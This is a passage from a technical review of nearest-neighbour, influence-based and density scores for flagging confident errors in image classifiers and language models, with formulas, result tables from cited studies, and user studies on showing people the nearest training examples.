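A malignant skin lesion that is small, bright and round may look more like the benign lesions in the training data than the malignant ones. A network that places it among the benign lesions will probably predict "benign" with high softmax confidence. The trust score is high because the nearest benign example is much closer than the nearest malignant one. DkNN's credibility is also high because most neighbours are benign at the late layers and probably at the early ones too. Many benign training images support the prediction, so a large number would have to be removed to change it. By this reasoning, all four scores fail together, and combining them does not help. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY has the same limit and cannot detect inputs that are truly typical of a wrong class.

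In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) held back the images from one cancer centre, trained a classifier on skin images from elsewhere and mapped the network's representations of both sets. Some malignant lesions from the held-back centre lay deep inside the benign cluster, and the classifier confidently misclassified several of them. Most confident errors, however, lay at the border between the clusters, and some were outliers.

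Example-based scores may be better at detecting errors at the border between classes, where neighbours should have mixed labels. They may also detect outliers, which should be far from their neighbours. But Bungert and colleagues didn't test any neighbour-based scores, and they judged positions from a three-dimensional map, which can distort distances.

The results were much worse for two types of lesion left out of training. Softmax confidence had an AURC of 49.3% on these lesions, compared with 0.5% on ordinary test images. The study's other eight scores, including entropy and ConfidNet, ranged from 45.5% to 51.1%. Lower accuracy explains part of the increase, but none of the scores was much help in screening out errors. Some benign lesions of the new types had the rough skin and irregular shape of malignant training lesions, and the two most confident errors seemed to be on lesions like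 these.

Whether the neighbours support an error can also depend on the representation used to find them. In an example from *NObSP*, a residual network classified a picket fence as a space heater with a softmax confidence of 0.90. The nearest training images by penultimate activations included two picket fences, which would have been a useful warning. The paper proposes a second representation, which records how much each activation contributes to the predicted class's score. The four nearest images in that representation were all space heaters, whose grilles resemble the slats of a fence.

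The second representation emphasises whatever led the network to predict "space heater", so the neighbours it finds tend to be space heaters. *NObSP* reports that this representation raised average neighbourhood purity on TinyImageNet from 0.654 to 0.713. But the paper also explains that misclassified images get neighbours from the wrongly predicted class. Those neighbours agree with the prediction, so the purity a user could compute would be high for these errors.

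### Misleading cues shared with the training data

A network may learn to rely on a cue that accompanies a class in the training data but has no real connection with it. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a residual network trained on ImageNet classified as "basketball". The ten training images of that class nearest to the photograph in the last hidden layer showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air.

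When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of a photograph of Obama, the prediction changed to "racket". The nearest training images of that class all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds. Like Obama, the players wore white and had a hand raised. An earlier study had used the photograph as an example of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the ball also contributed to the original prediction.

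The crop gives better evidence of which feature mattered to the prediction than the neighbours do. The neighbours share several features with the photograph, including the ball, clothing and arm position, so they do not isolate any one of them. Papernot and McDaniel also searched only the predicted class, so all ten neighbours had to be basketball images. A search of the whole training set could have shown how strongly the examples supported the prediction.

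A cue does not need to be much stronger than the real feature to mislead a distance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, analyse a model with two classes, 1 and −1. Each input has a real feature equal to its class, a cue equal to B or −B, and random noise. The cue has the same sign as the class in a share ρ of the examples. The average of class 1 is then ((2ρ − 1)B, 1), and the average of class −1 is its mirror image. Leaving noise aside, an input of class 1 with the wrong cue lies at (−B, 1), which is closer to the wrong average if

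$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1$$

If the cue matches the class 95% of the time, this happens as soon as B exceeds 1.05.

Suppose class 1 is waterbirds, class −1 is landbirds and the cue is the background, with B = 2. A waterbird photographed on land lies at (−2, 1), which is 3.8 from the waterbird average and 2.0 from the landbird average. If the network predicts "landbird", the ratio of these distances is 1.9, which makes the wrong prediction look reliable. Distances to individual training examples could still reveal the error, because other waterbirds on land lie at the same point and the nearest landbirds are 2 away. This only works if the training data contain enough waterbirds on land and the noise does not hide them.

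Softmax confidence is likely to be high for an error of this kind, because the network learned to rely on the cue. The trust score and DkNN score will also be high if most nearby examples share the cue. Influence-based support has the same weakness. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a cue, such as a hospital tag, to one class of hand X-rays and trained networks to classify the X-rays by bone age. They then used influence functions to rank the training images.

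For test images with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had the cue in the network that relied on it than in the network that did not. Someone who already suspects the cue could use this as evidence. But the images with the cue all belong to one class, so they also look like consistent support for the prediction, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of "illusory confidence". For test images without the cue, the researchers could not detect a difference between the two networks in how often the top-ranked examples had the input's true class.

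### Clusters of wrong labels

Ten near-identical dog photographs labelled "cat" can pass the trust score's filter because they lie close together. Suppose a similar photograph arrives and the network predicts "cat". The scores should then behave as follows, although this is reasoning and not an experimental result:

- **Softmax confidence** will be high if the network has memorised the ten wrong labels.
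- **The trust score** will be high because the nearest "cat" is one of the ten.
- **DkNN** with k = 75 will find the ten wrong labels at a late layer but perhaps 65 correctly labelled dogs as well, so "cat" will have little support. With 75 or more wrong labels in the cluster, DkNN would fail too.
- **Influence-based support** will be weak if removing the ten photographs is enough to flip the prediction. A larger cluster would make the support look stronger.

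Filtering by label disagreement would not necessarily solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues included such a filter in their software but did not test it. If the filter compares a mislabelled photograph with its nine nearest neighbours, all nine belong to the same cluster and have the same wrong label, so the filter keeps the photograph. With 75 neighbours, 66 would have a different label and the filter would remove it. But using that many neighbours could also remove correctly labelled examples of a small class.

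An apparent confident error can also come from a wrong label in the test data. DkNN's credibility helped to find such labels in MNIST and SVHN. *NObSP* shows an image labelled "rugby ball" that a network classified as "seashore". In both representations, the nearest training images were mostly beach scenes, which matched the image, so the label was probably wrong. Bungert and colleagues could not decide whether one of their most severe errors, a case deep inside the benign cluster, was a rare type of lesion or was wrongly labelled.

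### Inputs altered on purpose

Adversarial inputs often receive high softmax confidence for the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel reported that DkNN gave most of them low credibility, and concluded that it could largely identify them. However, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found that credibility could not effectively flag adversarial inputs without significantly reducing accuracy on clean ones.

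The trust score and influence-based support probably have the same problem, since an attacker who knows how a score works can try to make the altered input look well supported. Good results against a fixed set of attacks, such as those for Cohen and colleagues' influence-based detector, are therefore weak evidence that a score will work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Rare subgroups and small classes

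Examples can also cast doubt on a correct prediction because the training data contain few similar inputs. Waterbirds, a dataset often used to study misleading cues, has waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
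| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) points out that the two small groups resemble the large ones with the same background but have different labels. Suppose a network correctly classifies a waterbird on land whose nearest neighbours are all birds on land. At most 56 of DkNN's 75 neighbours at each layer can be waterbirds, so at least 19 disagree with the correct label. A waterbird on water could have no disagreeing neighbours.

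The trust score can have a different problem, because with α = 0.05 its filter removes about 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds. These could be all the waterbirds on land, if they are the most isolated. The nearest remaining waterbird would then be on water and possibly far away. CANARY uses the distance to the 100th nearest waterbird, so even without a filter the 100 nearest must include birds on water. Influence-based support may also be weak, because the prediction could depend on just 56 images, or 1.2% of the training set. Softmax confidence is likely to be lower too if the network uses the background, but it could be high if the network has learned to recognise the bird itself.

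Doubt about such inputs is often justified, because networks that rely on a cue make many of their errors on the exceptions. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) calculates the effect for a network that is wrong on 2% of images whose background matches the bird and 98% of the others. The exceptions are 5% of the images but would account for about 72% of the errors:

$$\frac{0.05\times0.98}{0.05\times0.98+0.95\times0.02}\approx0.72$$

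These error rates are assumptions about a network that relies almost entirely on the background. If better training reduced the error rate on the exceptions to 30%, a score that flagged all of them would be flagging correct predictions in 70% of those cases.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that among predictions with similar softmax confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. They define an input as atypical if it has a low probability density under every class, and they usually estimated this density by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features in the penultimate layer. They also proved that, in a simple logistic regression, overconfidence increases with atypicality, and increases more when there are fewer training examples.

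A second score needs this kind of difference to add value. But the difference holds on average, and their main measure was not a neighbour score, so the result does not show how many correct predictions the trust score or DkNN would wrongly flag.

Small classes cause a more basic problem for methods that count neighbours. A class with five training examples can supply at most five of DkNN's 75 neighbours at a layer, so DkNN will rarely predict it. Even when the network correctly predicts the class, at least 70 of those neighbours have other labels. If the network wrongly predicts a common class, most of the neighbours may have that same wrong label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that networks give too much probability to common classes when the input belongs to a rare one, so softmax confidence can also be high for this mistake. The trust score is less sensitive to class size because it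 needs only one close example from the class, provided that the filter keeps it.

### Representations that omit the feature that matters

Suppose two species of mushroom differ only in the colour of their gills, and a representation records the shape of the cap but not the gills. Each mushroom's neighbours will then be a mix of both species. A classifier that uses gill colour could be right with high softmax confidence, while the trust score is near 1 and about half the neighbours have a different label from the one it predicts. This can happen when the representation comes from a separate model, or from an early layer that has not yet combined the relevant details.

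Influence-based support uses the classifier's own gradients, so it does not depend on the separate representation. But if the classifier also ignores the gills, its gradients contain no information about them either. Softmax confidence should then be near 0.5 for both species if the training data contain equal numbers of each.

*NObSP* gives a milder case, a photograph of an Arabian camel that the network classified correctly with a softmax confidence of 0.91. The nearest images by penultimate activations included African elephants, which are also large animals in similar surroundings. For a correctly classified poncho, they included fur coats and vestments. The paper's second representation, which removes what the network did not use, found only camels for the first image and only ponchos for the second. It also hid the picket fences, so it can strengthen the support for wrong predictions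 as well as right ones.

Neighbour-based scores can also miss errors when the network's representation omits a relevant feature. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), subtle differences in how a machine acquires an image can make predictions worse without triggering distance-based alarms. The paper argues that the representation often suppresses the irregularities that cause the failure, so the affected image lies among ordinary images and its neighbours do not reveal the problem.

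### Distances in high dimensions

Even when a representation contains the right feature, many other features can obscure its effect on distances. Suppose two classes differ only in one feature, where their averages are 4 apart, and all D features vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance between two inputs is 2D if they belong to the same class and 2D + 16 if they belong to different classes. The table gives the square roots of these averages.

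| Features | Distance within a class | Distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 1.18 |
| 512 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 1.01 |

As the number of features grows, the distances between inputs become almost equal relative to their size, an effect researchers call distance concentration. With 512 features, the typical distances within a class and between classes differ by 0.25, but distances within a class vary with a standard deviation of about 1. The 511 features unrelated to the class then largely determine which examples are nearest.

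The compressed ratios alone would not make the ranking worse, because a ranking uses only their order. Softmax confidence can be largely unaffected by the irrelevant variation, because training can give the useful feature a large weight and the others weights near zero. In this example, a classifier that used only the useful feature would be right about 98% of the time for any number of features. Influence-based support does not rank examples by distance, so concentration does not affect it directly, though its estimates for deep networks can be unreliable for other reasons.

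High dimensions can also produce hubs, which are examples that appear among the neighbours of a great many inputs. Take 10,000 training examples and 10,000 new inputs from one class with 512 independent features. Each example is among the ten nearest neighbours of ten inputs on average, but the numbers are very uneven. With positions measured from the class average, the squared distance between an input x and an example y is

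$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2x^{\top}y$$

The term ‖y‖² has an average of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. If an example has a value of 448, its squared distance to every input, before the last term is included, is 64 lower than that of an average example. The last term varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of only about 45. The central example is therefore among the ten nearest neighbours of dozens of inputs, compared with about one for an example whose ‖y‖² is average. With two features this does not happen, because an example near the centre is close only to inputs that are also near the centre.

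A hub with a wrong label could distort the trust scores and DkNN counts of many inputs at once. Softmax confidence would change only if the wrong label had affected training. In this calculation, scaling every vector to length 1, as in the k-th-neighbour distance method, would remove the advantage of central examples. Scaling may work less well on real representations, whose classes do not all centre on the origin.

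Both calculations assume that the features vary independently. If 512 activations vary in only about 20 independent ways, the data has an intrinsic dimension of about 20. Distances then behave roughly as they do with 20 features, and hubs are less extreme. *NObSP* describes earlier work in which a decomposition of a network's activations needed only 45 samples, although the activations had many more dimensions, and attributes this to low intrinsic dimension. But a low intrinsic dimension does not help if the few directions in which the data varies reflect the background instead of the object.

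The trust score did about as well after Jiang and colleagues compressed image activations to 20 numbers, so noise across hundreds of activations was probably not the main obstacle there.

### Combining confidence with example support

Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide predictions into four groups by softmax confidence and typicality. A high-confidence prediction is usually reliable if the input is typical, but the model may be extrapolating if the input is atypical, such as a toy hog unlike any hog in the training images. An input that could be either a hog or a comic book can be typical and still deserve low confidence. Example support differs from typicality because it also depends on labels. A dog image that lies close to training images of cats is typical of the training data, but the prediction "dog" has weak support.

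Example-based scores can catch a confident error only if the prediction has weak support from the training examples. Suppose 1,000 confident predictions include 20 errors, and 100 of the predictions, including eight of the errors, have weak support. A person who reviewed those 100 would find the eight errors, a rate of 8% compared with 2% overall. The reviewer would also have to check 92 correct predictions, some of them for rare subgroups, and the other 12 errors would remain.

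| | Strong example support | Weak example support |
|---|---|---|
| **High softmax confidence** | Usually right. Likely causes of error: the input looks typical of the wrong class, shares a misleading cue or lies in a cluster of wrong labels. All the scores miss these errors. | Likely causes of error: the input is unfamiliar, or nearby examples favour another class. **Example-based scores can catch these confident errors**, but they also flag correct predictions for rare subgroups. |
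| **Low softmax confidence** | Likely cause of error: the input has features of two classes, but the nearest examples happen to come from the wrong one. Softmax confidence already gives a warning, which strong support may wrongly cancel. | Likely causes of error: the input is ambiguous, unfamiliar or from a poorly learned subgroup. Softmax confidence already flags it. |

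## Text and vision-language models

Searching for an input's neighbours is simple when a classifier was trained on a few thousand labelled examples. But most current text and image models are pretrained on a huge general collection before they are adapted to a particular task. CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text, was trained on 400 million captioned images. Language models are trained on even larger collections of text, which companies rarely publish.

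### Reference sets in place of training sets

For these models, the neighbours have to come from a smaller labelled collection, or reference set. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) add that even a searchable pretraining collection might not help, because a language model may do badly on parts of it, so closeness to it would not indicate a correct answer. They instead ask the model questions with known answers and use its good responses as the reference set.

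The score then measures similarity to the reference set, not to the data the model learned from. Suppose the reference set for a bird classifier built on CLIP contains only daytime photographs. A photograph of an owl at night may be far from all of them, even if CLIP saw thousands like it in pretraining and the classifier labels it correctly. A change in the inputs can therefore make the score less reliable without making the model less accurate.

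Some models go through fine-tuning, a second round of training on labelled examples of one task. The fine-tuning data can then serve as the reference set, although it is only a small part of the model's training data.

### Neighbours that vote on a fixed set of classes

In 2018, Wallace and colleagues used neighbours mainly to find the words that mattered to a prediction. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, used them to correct the confidence itself. They fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a pretrained text model, and stored the final-layer representation and label of every fine-tuning example. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies all the class scores of a new input by one weight before the softmax:

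$$W=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_k}{\tau}\Big)+\lambda\Big(\frac{S}{K}+b\Big)$$

Here d_k is the distance to the k-th nearest example, and S is the number of the K neighbours that have the predicted label. K was usually 32, and validation data determined α, τ, λ and b. The first term is large when the neighbours are close, and the second is large when many of them have the predicted label. The weight acts as a separate temperature for each input, so it changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

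In one test, a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews judged restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The weight averaged 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.27 for wrong ones. If the two class scores differ by 4, the softmax confidence is 0.98. A weight of 0.50 lowers it to 0.88, and a weight of 0.27 lowers it to 0.75. Without the label term, the average weights were 0.49 for correct predictions and 0.41 for wrong ones, so most of the difference came from the neighbours' labels.

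The table compares kNN-UE with softmax confidence and temperature scaling. Calibration error is in percentage points, and excess AURC is apparently in thousandths. The task in both MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but the two datasets take their sentences from different sources.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Calibration error: softmax | Temperature scaling | kNN-UE | Excess AURC: softmax | Temperature scaling | kNN-UE |
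|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Film reviews | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | 4.7 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 23.8 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 9.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 35.0 |

This comparison is fair, because all three scores use the same kind of fine-tuned classifier and temperature scaling had the same validation data. It also measures how much kNN-UE adds to the classifier's own scores, since the method starts from them. Calibration improved everywhere, but the ranking gain shrank when the source of the text changed. Excess AURC fell by about a quarter on familiar text, by 16% on restaurant reviews and by 7% on SNLI. Only the improvements on familiar text were statistically significant.

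Hashimoto and colleagues also report AUROCs, which changed by less than 0.3 points. All were 96% or higher, which seems too high for error detection, so they may instead measure how well the classifier separates the classes.

In a third task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in a text, including the neighbours' votes made the results worse. The excess AURC was 20.1 for the full method, 17.6 without the label term and 21.9 for softmax confidence. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that this happened because the task has many classes or because the classes differ in size.

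### Similarity built into the output layer

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces the softmax with a function that includes the neighbours. The language model stays fixed, and a small network called an adaptor learns to turn its final-layer representations into new representations and class scores. The function combines three quantities:

- **Similarity, q.** Starting from the nearest training example and moving outwards, count the examples that the adaptor classified correctly and whose label matches the prediction. Stop at the first one that fails.
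- **Distance, d.** Find the share of held-out examples that are further from their nearest training example than the new input is. Do this separately for each class and take the lowest share.
- **Magnitude, z.** This is the adaptor's ordinary class score.

The probability of class i is

$$p_i=\frac{(2+q)^{d\,z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{d\,z_c}}$$

Suppose two classes have scores that differ by 2. With d = 0.5 and q = 98, the predicted class has probability 0.99. If the nearest example has a different label, q is 0 and the probability falls to 0.67. If q stays at 98 but the input is unusually far away, with d = 0.1, the probability is 0.72. An input further away than any held-out example has d = 0, which makes all classes equally likely.

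Training recomputes q and d after each pass through the data. The full method then accepts a prediction only if its probability and similarity both pass thresholds. Schmaltz sets these thresholds on held-out data, aiming for 95% accuracy in every class.

The table gives results for Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the accuracy of the accepted predictions, followed by the approximate share of predictions accepted. In the softmax columns, the accepted predictions are those with a confidence of at least 0.95.

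| Test data | Model's own softmax | Adaptor with softmax | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, as in training | 93% of 98% | 99% of 84% | 99% of 68% |
| Social media posts | 78% of 96% | 85% of 10% | 100% of under 2% |
| True-or-false statements | 84% of 97% | 87% of 41% | 100% of 12% |

The adaptor with softmax is the fairest baseline because it has the same design and training data as the full method's adaptor. On film reviews, it was as accurate as the full method and accepted more predictions. On the other two tests, the statements and posts differed from those in training, and the full method stayed accurate by rejecting almost every prediction. That is safer than the model's own softmax, which accepted nearly all the posts and was wrong on 22% of them.

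However, the accuracies apply to different shares of the data, so they do not show which score ranks predictions better. A stricter softmax threshold might also have left only correct predictions. The full method accepted only 12% of the statements, or about 29, and a true error rate of 10% would produce no errors among 29 about one time in 20. With Mixtral, a 47-billion-parameter model, no threshold met the 95% target for the statements, so the method rejected them all.

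### Comparing images with images

CLIP can classify images without any training on the task. It turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and compares the representation of the image with that of each phrase. A softmax over the similarities gives the class probabilities. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, note that CLIP's image and text representations lie in separate regions, and that some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing images with images. Their method, TrustVLM, works as follows:

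1. For each class, average the representations of 16 labelled images to form a prototype. The representations can come from CLIP or from a separate image model.
2. Classify the new image with CLIP and record the softmax confidence.
3. Find the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class, and add it to the confidence.

A prediction with a confidence of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.30 scores 1.20. It ranks below one with a confidence of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.60, which scores 1.35.

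Across ten datasets, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 82.2%, the similarity had 77.2%, and their sum had 87.0%. The gain of 4.8 points over softmax confidence is far larger than the average gains from combining scores in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, probably because the similarity came from DINOv2, a separate model trained without text. When the prototypes came from CLIP's own image encoder, the sum reached 84.7%, so about half the gain depended on the second model. With DINOv2, AUROC rose by about 9 points for flowers and satellite images but by only 0.1 for cars and pets.

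Softmax confidence was at a disadvantage because it used neither the labelled images nor the second model. Both can also be used to prevent errors instead of flagging them. When Dong and colleagues let the prototypes influence the predictions, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 76.3%, and accuracy on flowers rose from 67% to 99%. The AUROC was lower, at 84.3%, but the AURC fell from 0.168 to 0.112 because there were fewer errors. Tip-Adapter, an earlier method that uses the same labelled images to improve CLIP's predictions, had a softmax AUROC of 82.9%. With equal labelled data, image similarity therefore improves AUROC by about 1.4 points, although the two classifiers make different errors.

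Most of the gain also disappeared when the reference images came from a different source. Dong and colleagues tested TrustVLM on four ImageNet variants, which contain sketches, artworks, unusually hard photographs and newly collected ones. AUROC rose by an average of 2.0 points with prototypes from the same variant, but by only 0.8 points with prototypes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. With these ordinary prototypes, AUROC on the hard photographs fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

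### What a neighbour's label means in free text

In the methods above, every answer comes from a fixed list, so a neighbour's label either matches the prediction or doesn't. Free text has no such list. For example, a language model might answer "1932" when asked the year a certain bridge opened, and the nearest stored example might be a question about another bridge, with the correct answer "1937". If the label is the answer itself, it doesn't match the prediction, although both answers may be right. If the label is "correct", it shows only that the model got a similar question right. Hashimoto and colleagues left free text to future work.

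*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) uses the second kind of label, marking each training document as verified or not. The documents can come from many tasks. These labels let the neighbours vote again, but a right and a wrong answer to the same question may differ by a single word and lie close together.

*ASK-NN* (2026) needs no labels or reference set. It takes the model's hidden states, which are its internal representations of words, and treats those for the prompt and those for the response as two samples. A nearest-neighbour test measures how much the samples differ, and a large difference suggests that the response has departed from the prompt. This could reveal a summary that strays from its source, but probably not a wrong date when the prompt contains no date. The test detected unsupported answers better than another two-sample test on most of the datasets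 and models, but this result does not show how it compares with the model's own probabilities.

### Density scores from hidden states

Many error detectors for free text are separate classifiers trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether a response is right. Density scores instead measure how typical a response's hidden states are of a reference set. A common density score is the Mahalanobis distance to the average of the whole set. The counterpart of softmax confidence is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in its response.

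Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three language models. Two versions of the Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and a third density score was among the five worst in 7. Sequence probability was a strong baseline, though no score was reliable everywhere. All three models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the ranking may differ for current models.

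Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density scores fail because a model's wrong answers come from the same process as its right ones and need not look unusual. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this with a related result. Detectors based on hidden states were much better at catching false answers when the answers were unconnected to anything the model had learned about the subject than when they drew on learned associations. False answers that draw on learned associations resemble an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

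Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that density scores for whole responses were usually no better than chance. They improved the scores by averaging the distances of individual tokens, using several layers, and building the reference set only from good responses. A linear regression trained on responses of known quality combined the scores from different layers. They added sequence probability either as another input to the regression or through a hybrid rule.

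The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The ratio is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. "Other data" means that the training data excluded the test dataset.

| Test data | Sequence probability | Density alone | Regression, same data | Regression, other data | Hybrid, same data | Hybrid, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
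| Medical questions | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Science questions | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Multiple choice | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Adding density usually improved on sequence probability when the training data came from the same dataset. When the training data came from elsewhere, the regression did worse than sequence probability on two of the five datasets. The hybrid rule was safer, but it clearly helped only on science questions and multiple choice.

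The comparison gives the density methods an advantage because they learned from labelled responses and sequence probability did not. On a dataset of news summaries, sequence probability ranked the responses worse than chance. Labelled data would be enough to detect this and reverse the ranking, so some of the density methods' gain on that dataset may come from the labels rather than from density.

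### Hidden states against a stronger baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used the same labelled data to train a baseline error predictor and a linear classifier on the model's hidden states. The baseline used everything observable outside the hidden states, including the prompt, the response, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the classifier's score to the baseline. One task was to recall the identifiers of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, where an error meant inventing an identifier. The other was multiple choice.

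| Task | Model | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Identifiers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

The figures are AUROCs. Hidden states alone did better on the identifiers than on multiple choice, but they added much less. The identifier itself was a strong clue, scoring 0.983 for Qwen2.5. This may be partly because the same invented identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. The study does not show how well the scores would work on new identifiers.

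The gain from hidden states on multiple choice also depended on the baseline. Llama 3.1 often explained its choice, and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included the full explanation. Removing the token probabilities and the agreement between answers from the baseline increased the gain but made the combined score worse. A neighbour score computed from the same hidden states would also overlap with the baseline, and would add more only if it found information that the trained classifier missed.

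## Whether people spot errors better when shown the neighbours

When a person makes the final decision, an interface can show them the nearest training examples or just a number, such as the share of the ten nearest examples whose label matches the prediction. Which one they see can change their decision. In *NObSP*'s example, a picket fence was classified as a space heater, and the nearest images were space heaters too, so a score based on labels could be high. Someone who sees the heaters next to the fence will probably notice that they are different objects.

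Seeing the examples can also mislead people. A novice who sees a rare flycatcher next to five photographs of a similar species may accept the wrong name because the birds look alike. An expert might reject the name without seeing any neighbours. Displayed examples should therefore help most when people can tell two classes apart side by side but can't name them unaided.

A user study can show that examples help people spot errors beyond what softmax confidence offers only if it compares people who see just the confidence with people who see both the confidence and the examples. Several of the best-known studies did not show participants the confidence.

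### Guessing what a classifier will do

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 online participants to guess the output of a classifier that sorts photographs into baseball and other subjects, mostly other sports. Participants judged 60 images in three blocks of 20. For each image, they gave their own answer, guessed the classifier's answer and then learned what it was. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the image's four nearest neighbours. Neither group saw the classifier's confidence.

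In the last block, the group with neighbours correctly guessed the classifier's output for 14.3 of the 20 images on average, compared with 12.8 for the other group, a statistically clear difference. But the classifier was right on 14 images in every block, so a participant who assumed it never made mistakes would have scored 14, about the same as the group with neighbours, without spotting any errors.

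Seeing the neighbours also made participants' own answers less accurate. The experimental group labelled 98.9% of the images correctly in the first block, before the neighbours appeared, but 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. The other group stayed at about 98%. On two images, 73% and 56% of the people who saw neighbours gave the right answer, compared with 99% of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues had chosen images whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller on typical images. Still, a reviewer who looks at neighbours may no longer give an independent opinion of the input.

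### Neighbours that show the classifier's other mistakes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared neighbours with feature-based explanations, which show how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Most of the 26 participants were familiar with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half judged a person's profession from a short biography.

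Each participant first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases again with the classifier's prediction and one of two types of explanation, eight cases with each type. The neighbour display showed the two nearest training examples, their true labels and the classifier's predictions for them. It did not include the classifier's confidence in its prediction for the case being decided.

The classifier was right on 62.5% of the cases. The table gives participants' accuracy.

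| Task | Alone | With feature-based explanations | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People therefore did better when shown the neighbours than they did alone, and better than the classifier. The sample was small, and the improvement over working alone was statistically significant only for professions.

However, seeing neighbours improved participants' answers only when the prediction was right. Summing the counts that Chen and colleagues report for both tasks, participants got 88 of these 130 decisions right alone and 114 after seeing neighbours. In the 78 decisions where the prediction was wrong, the number of correct answers fell from 38 to 34. Participants who saw feature-based explanations did worse on wrong predictions, with 16 correct answers out of 78.

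The study had no condition that showed only the prediction, so part of the gain may come from seeing a prediction that was usually right. Participants had also already worked through every case once.

The counts also show that people looked at whether the classifier had misclassified the neighbours. When the prediction was wrong, participants answered correctly in 20 of 23 decisions if the classifier had also misclassified both neighbours, but in only 5 of 22 if it had misclassified one and 9 of 33 if it had misclassified neither. When the prediction was right, the classifier had never misclassified both neighbours.

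An interface could provide that warning without showing any examples. A rule that flagged every case in which the classifier misclassified both neighbours would have caught 23 of the 78 wrong predictions without flagging any correct ones. Participants' comments while deciding suggest that the examples themselves sometimes helped too. One participant correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned art venues similar to those in both its neighbours, which were biographies of professors.

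### Examples that make wrong advice convincing

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found that examples can make people too willing to follow a classifier. They asked 274 people to name the species in 12 bird photographs. Participants answered, saw the classifier's suggestion and could then change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw a feature-based heatmap, the two nearest training images, or those images with heatmaps. No group saw the classifier's confidence.

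The study used two measures of reliance: how often participants switched to a correct suggestion when their first answer was wrong, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the suggestion was wrong.

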